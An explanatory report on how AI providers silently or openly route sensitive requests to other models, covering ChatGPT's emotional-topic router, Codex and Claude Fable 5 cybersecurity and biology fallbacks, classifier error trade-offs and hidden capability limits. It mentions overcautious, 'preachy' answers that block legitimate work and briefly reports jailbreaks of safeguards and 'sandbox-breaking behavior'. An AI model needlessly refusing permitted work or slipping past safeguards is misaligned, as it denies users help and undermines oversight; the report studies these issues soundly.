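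In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through its safety rules before they answer. OpenAI said that in its tests, these models followed the rules more consistently than other models and better resisted attempts to get around them.

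A week earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but break its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If so, it was hard to justify leaving a person in crisis with GPT-4o.

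OpenAI published that admission on 26 August, the day the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family alleges ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself. The family is suing for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI didn't name the case in either post, but it wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak earlier than planned. The lawsuit probably influenced the routing plan too, although OpenAI hasn't said so.

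### What users met in late September

On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. In his statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025), the trigger had become "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

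The system handled each message separately, so it could send one to a reasoning model, or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive and emotional topics, and leave the next with the user's chosen model. ChatGPT named the active model only when asked. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that users couldn't turn the switching off. Turley was answering what he called "strong reactions to 4o responses", although some of those responses had evidently come from other models.

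A user called Lex published technical data from 48 exchanges that listed the replacement model as "gpt-5-chat-safety". Turley didn't mention such a model, so the name remains the users' claim. The Decoder reported that others had found similar results, and that users believed another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", handled possibly illegal requests.

In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), Lex argues that the system reacted to affection as well as distress. GPT-5 answered the message "Distil that last reply for me", while the safety model answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot). This suggests that affection influenced the routing, but the two messages came at different points in a conversation, and OpenAI's router takes earlier messages into account. Lex's analysis of messages that triggered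 a switch also doesn't show how many equally warm messages did not trigger one.

On 3 October OpenAI switched these conversations to GPT-5 Instant so that users would get answers sooner. The change applied to anyone who had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update had made GPT-5 Instant as good as GPT-5 Thinking at handling these conversations.

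### In what sense the replacement was weaker

As in a fallback, a safety classifier triggered the switch, but at least in September it could move the user to a reasoning model, which was more expensive and, by OpenAI's usual ranking, stronger. By that ranking, the angry subscribers who called the replacement models inferior were mistaken.

These users missed other things, and Willison quotes one who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". Answers to emotional messages differ in whether they recognize danger, how warm they sound, how quickly they arrive, and whether they help with the task. The quality formula used earlier scored each answer only as right or wrong. Here each of these dimensions needs its own score, and a change of model can raise one and lower another.

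OpenAI's main evidence concerns danger and compliance with its rules. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations to compare the October version of GPT-5 with older models. Automated graders also scored the October version against the August one.

| Type of conversation | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
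|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings matter more, because they compare the new model with the one that many of the rerouted users had chosen. But the ratings are reported as relative figures, so a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of answers to 19%, or from 4% to 2%. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to draw bad answers, so both models would do better in ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the answers, compared with about half for two people guessing at random between good and bad.

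The automated scores probably overstate the improvement. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new version can look better simply by failing on different cases. The update may also have slightly reduced factual accuracy, which fell from 46% to 44% on SimpleQA, though a change that small could be mostly noise.

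OpenAI also decided what counted as an undesired answer. Few people would dispute its standard for suicide, but its rules on emotional reliance discourage language that might deepen a user's dependence on the chatbot. A model can therefore score higher by keeping more distance, and some GPT-4o users were complaining about that distance. The 42% figure shows that the new model followed OpenAI's policy on attachment better, but not that these users were wrong to prefer the old one.

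The closest thing to an outside test partly contradicts the complaint. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on 14 scripted conversations, including some about grief, suicidal thoughts and attachment to an AI companion. Each model ran each conversation five times, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
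|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores don't differ significantly. Crisis detection improved, while advice safety fell because the newer models more readily gave advice that only professionals should give under the scoring rules. In the conversation about panic attacks, advice safety dropped from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

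The researchers used their own product as the judge, and all three models scored so high on empathy that the scores barely distinguished them. GPT-5-mini also wasn't one of the two GPT-5 models that OpenAI had named as destinations for sensitive conversations. A model may validate someone's feelings in every reply and score high on empathy, yet still seem unfamiliar to a regular user. Keeman and Keeman give good reason to doubt that newer models stopped responding to feelings, but they didn't ask GPT-4o's users what they missed.

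### A suicidal user, a novelist and a widow

A classifier might flag all three of these messages to GPT-4o. One person writes that they want to die. A novelist asks for help with a scene in which a character kills himself. A widow writes that she has laid the table for two again and would like some company.

As a made-up example, suppose that on a ten-point scale the replacement model is three points better than GPT-4o at recognizing danger, two points worse on warmth and three points worse at fiction. The effect of the switch on a message is the sum of these differences, each weighted by how much that quality matters for the message.

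| Message | Weight on danger (+3) | Weight on warmth (−2) | Weight on fiction (−3) | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal user | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Novelist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.4 |
| Widow, if danger matters less | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Widow, if danger matters as much | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

For the suicidal user, the evidence favors the switch. The difference is clearest in Keeman and Keeman's script in which a minor reveals self-harm, where GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early replies and GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Warmth still matters, since a person who feels brushed off may stop writing. Switching one message at a time is also risky. If the next message looks ordinary, GPT-4o may answer it, even though its meaning depends on what came before.

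Switching models probably makes ChatGPT less helpful to the novelist, and by OpenAI's own standard it shouldn't. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (16 September 2025), Altman wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult who wants to write a story depicting a suicide. A more cautious model might still agree, but soften the scene or interrupt it with a hotline number. Even a competent reply could break the style of a chapter that GPT-4o had been helping to write. None of OpenAI's October tests covered fiction. There is a case for some caution, because a person in danger can present a real request as a story. A model that reads the context well could write the scene without usable details of a method. Altman also wrote that ChatGPT wouldn't discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing, and that OpenAI would treat users as under 18 when it was unsure of their age. An adult novelist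 could therefore be refused by mistake.

The widow is the difficult case. With these numbers, the switch helps her only if recognizing danger makes up more than 40% of what matters in the reply, and she would probably give that less weight than OpenAI would. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, but one message about a dinner table isn't enough to tell whether she has friends. OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over people. In it, ChatGPT says it is glad of the conversation and is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", then asks what makes talking to it easier. Someone drifting into isolation might find that kind, but a widow who sees her daughter every weekend and only wanted to talk about her husband might find it insulting.

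### The objection from adult choice

One of the users Nield quotes wrote, "Adults deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow, context, and risk tolerance." This argument doesn't depend on GPT-4o being safer or better, because adults make many choices that aren't the safest available. Subscribers had paid for a choice of models that included GPT-4o, and Altman had promised less than two weeks earlier to "treat our adult users like adults". By switching them to another model with no opt-out, OpenAI put its judgment of their state of mind above their own.

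Users had already raised the issue of choice when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from that backlash and found attachment to the model in 27% of them. Others complained about lost work or about the decision itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one person wrote. People who post in a protest are a selected group, so the figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

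The objection is stronger because real emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 50 in every 100,000. A classifier that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would find 45 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, or about 22 for each message it correctly flagged. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other messages, it would still raise about two false alarms for each correct flag. OpenAI hasn't published the router's error rates, but it acknowledges that detecting a useful share of these conversations means accepting some false positives.

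Many people would accept even 22 slightly stiff replies to reach one person in danger. But the stiff replies go repeatedly to people whose ordinary conversations are emotional, and a chatbot that changes character every few messages is of little use to them.

The people most likely to use an opt-out would be those most attached to GPT-4o, who may include some of those most at risk. Someone in acute distress may also want something they wouldn't have chosen a week earlier. These are good reasons to override a user's choice when a message shows acute distress, but poor reasons to do so for every emotional topic, where few people are in danger and the safer model has less to add. OpenAI's plan of 2 September is therefore much easier to defend than the broader system Turley described.

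Altman later conceded part of the point, writing on 14 October that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He was referring to the restrictions in general and did not mention the router. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions in most cases.

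### After GPT-4o left ChatGPT

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. OpenAI said that newer models had incorporated what people liked about GPT-4o, with better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses", a complaint probably familiar to the rerouted users.

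According to Fortune, many of those who remained felt that GPT-5.2 lacked GPT-4o's understanding, partly because of its added safeguards. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the protest between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu counts the September switching among the changes that turned users against OpenAI while they could still select GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Developers can still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but the newest fixed version there dates from November 2024. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the API version that had followed ChatGPT's later updates.

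GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT ended the main conflict over this routing, since users could no longer select the model. On the same day, OpenAI also retired GPT-5 Instant, the model that had received the rerouted conversations. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety on some plans, but OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 don't list a new model for conversations that show distress.

OpenAI now describes its work on such conversations mostly as training and context for the default model. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests on hard cases, the summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference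 between answers with and without them. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which is closer to the original "acute distress" than to Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics", and the post doesn't mention moving anyone to another model. The same month, OpenAI announced an optional feature that doesn't change which model answers but can alert someone an adult user has chosen in advance if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide.

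Training the default model this way avoids sudden changes of voice mid-conversation, but it doesn't remove the conflict between caution and warmth. If GPT-5.5 Instant is too guarded with the widow, the cause is now the model itself, and she can't go back to GPT-4o.

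## Sending cybersecurity and biology questions to less capable models

Providers send cybersecurity and biology questions to another model because it is less capable, whereas OpenAI moved emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a model it considered better suited to them. Using a weaker model for these questions lets providers sell a very strong model to everyone without giving its full capabilities to a person planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. But programmers, doctors and biologists ask about the same subjects, so they can get the weaker model too.

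### Rerouting in Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove obstacles that keep attackers from working on a large scale. OpenAI did this as a precaution because, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, though it had no definitive evidence that it had.

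Two classifiers monitored what users typed, what the model wrote and how it used its tools. A fast one picked out everything related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model sorted that material by risk. Teaching and ordinary security work counted as low-risk. Complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning counted as high-risk "dual use", because defenders and attackers both need them. Stealing credentials or writing working malware counted as harmful. OpenAI sent some of the high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model, and recorded strikes against each account.

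It's unclear how much hacking ability the switch removed. OpenAI tested both models on 11 simulated network attacks, up to 16 times each. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 10 of the attacks at least once and GPT-5.2 completed seven. But in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.2 solved 100% of the network attack challenges and GPT-5.3-Codex 86%. GPT-5.2 also scored higher at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, 80% to 72%. Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

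OpenAI could apply the restriction to a whole account. In *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, it told people with affected accounts to verify their identity if they wanted GPT-5.3-Codex back. A developer whose work on a login system looked suspicious could therefore also get GPT-5.2 when working on an unrelated website. OpenAI didn't publish how many flags led to a restriction. The system card mentions strikes, and identity checks for people who frequently use high-risk functions, so one flag may often not have been enough.

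OpenAI looked at accounts because it had found serious cyber risk easier to judge from a whole campaign than from single actions. The drawback is that the more requests a developer sends, the more likely the account is to be flagged by mistake. If one harmless request in 1,000 set off a flag, a developer who sent 500 harmless requests would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once.

### A log from 12 February

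On 12 February, a subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning noticed that it was much slower and felt different. They turned on Codex's logs and found that "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" was answering. They posted the log on the forum Hacker News under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), and suspected that the cybersecurity checks had caused the switch. They later wrote that the switching had returned even though they had verified their identity.

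The log is good evidence of the switch. The change in speed is much weaker evidence, because another user had found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor, according to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. But the log doesn't show why the switch happened, and the first user didn't describe the work, so outsiders can't confirm that a classifier had flagged it by mistake.

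Someone else in the OpenAI thread complained that "false triggers about cybersecurity" were locking people out. They quoted a notice in which OpenAI told users to verify their identity to regain access and promised to add notifications to every version of Codex. On its help page, OpenAI acknowledged that the checks might occasionally flag legitimate security work or unrelated work. It expected them to affect a very small portion of traffic and asked users to report mistakes.

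### OpenAI's later rules

OpenAI planned to replace most of the account-level checks in Codex with checks on individual requests. In June 2026, the help page still described this as a plan and listed GPT-5.2 as the fallback model.

Developers who use OpenAI's API face different rules. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, describes errors and suspensions instead of answers from a weaker model. If a customer's traffic crosses certain thresholds, OpenAI can withdraw access to these models, apparently for seven days unless the customer appeals.

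The suspension can affect people who sent nothing suspicious, because OpenAI may suspend an entire company that doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier. If the company does provide identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the person concerned, after warnings and a human review. For customers whose data it has agreed not to store, OpenAI also checks individual requests and can return an error in the middle of an answer.

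### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback models

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations, while Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model.

The biology classifier sent most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure that this was enough. Its new model could help with real laboratory work, and well-resourced attackers might disguise dangerous research as ordinary science. Anthropic said it would narrow the restriction later.

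Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate could be much higher for some groups of users. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and had a fallback in every one, while everyone else had one in 1% of theirs, the overall rate would be about 4%.

The fallback model now depends on the subject. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* with those for the Opus models and for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

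| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, for most requests |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in autumn 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, for dual-use research |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5, for dual-use research |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 can replace another model in biology and still need a replacement in cybersecurity, because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that worry the company most, so it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions under much the same safeguards as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and 5.5 block distillation attempts without sending them to another model. Opus 5.5 and the Fable models also restrict some requests about developing frontier language models.

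The classifiers check everything the model takes in, including files, search results, Claude's stored memories and material from connected services. A person who asks Claude to format a table in a toxicology report could get the weaker model because of the report's contents. Anthropic also adjusts the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 using signals about how much it trusts an account, so two people could ask the same question and get different models.

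### What happens to the rest of the conversation

After a fallback in Claude's apps, the less capable model stays selected until the user switches back. This is sticky routing applied to models instead of servers. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger another fallback.

With sticky routing, a flagged question and every question after it go to the weaker model until the user switches back. If each question in a 20-question conversation has a 1% chance of being flagged and the user never switches back, the weaker model would write about 10% of the answers on average. It would write only 1% if it received just the flagged questions. A biologist whose first question concerns a virus may get the weaker model for later questions about statistics, a budget and a cover letter.

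Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can rewrite the request or send it to a less capable model themselves. This gives them more control, but it interrupts their work every time a classifier wrongly flags a request.

Developers have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, they get a refusal, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text Fable 5 has already written, so two models can write parts of the same answer. When a program runs several AI agents at once, only the agent that triggered the classifier changes models. The others stay on Fable 5, so the change doesn't lower quality throughout the job.

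### Why most fallbacks can be harmless

Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It sends 950 dangerous requests and 9,990 harmless ones to the weaker model, so about 91% of the rerouted requests are harmless.

As in the example of suicidal messages to ChatGPT, this happens because dangerous requests are rare. If 100,000 of the million requests were dangerous, the same classifier would flag 95,000 of them and 9,000 harmless ones, so only 9% of fallbacks would be harmless.

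OpenAI has published real figures for the reasoning model that monitored GPT-5.3-Codex, using examples that security experts had labeled.

| What the monitor checked | Share of risky examples it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the flags on prompts and 76% of those on answers were therefore wrong. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, including borderline requests and attacks that had succeeded against an earlier version, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. Most everyday requests are easier to classify, which raises the share of correct flags, but far fewer of them are dangerous, which lowers it.

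The results also depend on what a provider counts as an error. For Anthropic, a false positive is a flagged request outside the restricted category. If the classifier flags a virologist's legitimate, harmless question about a dangerous pathogen, it has worked as Anthropic intended, so the flag doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic reported that, as of September 2026, biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, but Fable could still be blocking much of a professional biologist's work.

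### The trade between false alarms and misses

Like the GPT-5 router, a safety classifier typically has a threshold. Lowering it catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. Three thresholds might give these results for the same million requests, using invented error rates.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Share of fallbacks that are harmless |
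|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 56% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium sends about 60 more harmless requests to a less capable model for each additional dangerous request caught, and lowering it from medium to low sends 999. Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous request than to reroute a harmless one.

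Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous, m the extra harm if the strong model answers a dangerous request, and c the cost of giving a harmless user the weaker model. Letting the request through has an expected cost of p·m, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c. The provider should flag the request when p·m is larger than (1 − p)·c, which is the same as

p > c / (c + m)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. In this example, the average request has about that chance. A provider worried about biological weapons could therefore end up blocking almost everyone who asks about growing a virus.

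Anthropic made its cybersecurity safeguards stricter in July 2026. Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government had placed export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to suspend them worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

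A provider can reduce this tradeoff by building a classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) describes how the company did this. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define restricted biology, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

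The update mainly helped students, people asking everyday health questions, and doctors and nurses doing clinical tasks. Fable 5 still falls back to a less capable model for dual-use questions in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient threshold. Anthropic's diagram of the change suggests that both contributed. It shows a smaller safety margin, which is the range of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are very probably harmless.

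Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two categories, cybersecurity must have accounted for roughly three quarters of them under Fable 5.1. By Anthropic's own assessment, the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

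### Fallback, refusal or a later release

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. The earlier example supports this for harmless users. Suppose the strong model would answer 90% of the 9,990 wrongly flagged requests correctly and the fallback model 70%. Users would lose 8,991 correct answers if the provider refused all these requests, but 1,998 if it sent them to the fallback model. Because wrongly flagging a request then does less harm, the provider can use a broader classifier.

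The argument for fallback is weaker for dangerous requests, since a weaker model may give an attacker help that a refusal would not. Fallback is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses on its own. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 have their own safeguards and can block a request that Fable has routed to them.

Anthropic could also have held Fable 5 back until the classifiers had improved much more, which it estimates would have delayed the release by weeks or months. During that time, biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, the same model that Fable's fallbacks gave them, and everyone else would have gone without the stronger model. So the disappointment of biologists is a poor argument for delay.

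A better argument for a delay is that classifiers miss some dangerous requests. At the medium threshold in the example, 50 dangerous requests per million reach the strong model, and a delay would have stopped all of them for as long as it lasted. Before the launch, testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on any request. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and the Amazon report led to export controls within days of the release.

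Anthropic says that the technique in the report exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models. If so, the episode did little harm, but it still suggests that the classifiers were less ready in June than Anthropic believed. The case for releasing early was stronger for biology, where Anthropic blocked almost everything at first, than for cybersecurity, where it tried to allow routine work and block only attacks.

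### What biologists and defenders lose

The loss is small on broad tests of science. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for Fable 5.2 and for Mythos 5.2, the same model with reduced safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

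Specialists lose more when their questions go to a less capable model. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 over those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. Opus 4.8, which answers Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests, is older and would probably do worse than Opus 5.5.

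Biologists may also have to pay for the blocked request. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic didn't charge when a classifier stopped a request before any answer had begun. By autumn it was charging for such blocks in biology, though not in cybersecurity, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It charges for the answer from Opus as well, at Opus rates.

Weaker answers to cybersecurity questions can create danger, because defenders need to find a flaw before an attacker does. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks welcomed the public release of Fable 5 for this reason in Help Net Security's *Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). He argued that a capability only 200 organizations have "barely moves the needle", while defenders everywhere could use a public model on their own code. Fable 5 only partly meets this need. It helps with routine security tasks, but a less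 capable model answers questions about penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems.

The research firm Forrester is more pessimistic in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Mythos requires both approval and a large budget, and Forrester concludes that the divide between the haves and have-nots in cybersecurity has widened. A hospital with two IT staff is less likely than a bank to have the approval or the budget, but attackers can use whatever models they can get against both institutions.

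### Access for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to reduce these problems by checking who the user is. Verification changes the base rate of dangerous requests. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified security teams were dangerous, the classifier in the example would flag about 1,050 harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught, compared with about 11 for the general public. Using the same threshold for both groups would make little sense.

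OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could apply for a whole team. The program covered penetration testing, malware analysis and similar work, but people who frequently asked for help with harmful actions could still lose access. OpenAI later divided the program into levels. Approval for Daybreak Blue is specific to a person or service, a project, a model and a product. Daybreak Red's specialist models require separate approval.

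Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to organizations it had chosen itself. Its Project Glasswing started with about 50 organizations in April 2026 and had grown to roughly 200 by June. On 6 October, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that security teams could apply for one of three levels of access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which now includes the previously excluded Opus 5.5. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organizations stronger models for their own research and development, with fewer restrictions on biology.

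Some defenders can get help without joining. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces $35 million in credits for organizations that fix vulnerabilities in open-source software.

Verification is easier for some people than for others. Anthropic's biology program is for organizations, so an independent researcher or a student without a participating laboratory may be unable to join. Mythos models also require customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default, which can be a problem for a company working on an unpatented drug. An attacker may pass the checks with a false or stolen identity, or may already work for an approved organization. OpenAI lists this risk among those that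 remain in its program and still monitors verified users, so their requests can trigger a classifier.

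## Whether users are told: labelled switches and hidden limits

A fallback does less damage when the user knows about it. A biologist who sees that Opus answered in place of Fable can check the answer more carefully or take the question elsewhere. Providers have varied widely in how much they disclose about such changes. For two days in June 2026, Anthropic weakened Fable 5's answers on one subject and gave affected users no sign of it.

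### Four degrees of disclosure

| What the user gets | Known case | How the user finds out |
|---|---|---|
| A notice with each switched answer | Fallbacks from Fable 5 in Claude's apps | Reads the notice |
| A model name in the logs | GPT-5.2 answering for GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Turns on the logs and looks |
| An answer when asked | Emotional messages in ChatGPT, September 2025 | Asks the chatbot |
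| Nothing | Fable 5's limits on AI development, June 2026 | Can only guess from the answers |

Users who don't suspect a change of model will learn of it only if they are notified. Without a notice, the change is silent routing, even if a suspicious user could discover it. A log is good evidence for those who can read it, because software records which model wrote each answer. Asking the chatbot takes no technical skill but is less reliable. ChatGPT chose a model for each message separately, so the model that answered "Which model are you?" may not have written the previous reply.

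Disclosure of the same fallback can also vary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that when developers opt in to automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, an entry in the data returned with the answer shows that a fallback occurred. Someone using another company's product built on Fable may therefore learn of a fallback only if that company tells them.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

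When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it promised in its launch post to tell users about every fallback to Opus 4.8. The post left out one restriction, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

It concerned requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and chip design for machine learning. Fable would answer such requests less effectively, with no notice to the user and no switch to another model.

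Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see. Steering vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its answers toward or away from some behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, the adjustable numbers in a model. A provider can switch such an addition on for some requests and off for others.

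Anthropic didn't specify in the card which methods it used or how much worse the answers became. According to the original text, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes in full, Claude would "still respond helpfully" and change little except in its effectiveness at this kind of work. Achieving this seems to have taken some effort, since early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, according to a later passage in the card about the model's welfare.

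Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. For those organizations, the share could have been much higher. Assuming every limited request came from them, the limits would have affected 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic, or 3% if they sent 1%. Outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's estimate.

### Why this was not routing

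Here the same model answered every time, with altered input, altered activations or a few added weights, whereas a router picks from several models. To the user, the effect is the same as a switch to a weaker model, and the loss in quality on a topic is calculated the same way as for a fallback.

A log of model names wouldn't have revealed the hidden limits, because it would correctly have listed Fable 5 for every answer. A developer's program can count classifier blocks, however, because Anthropic marks those responses with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The distinction between switching models and limiting one is least clear for fine-tuning, since a model with added weights is arguably a different model under the same name.

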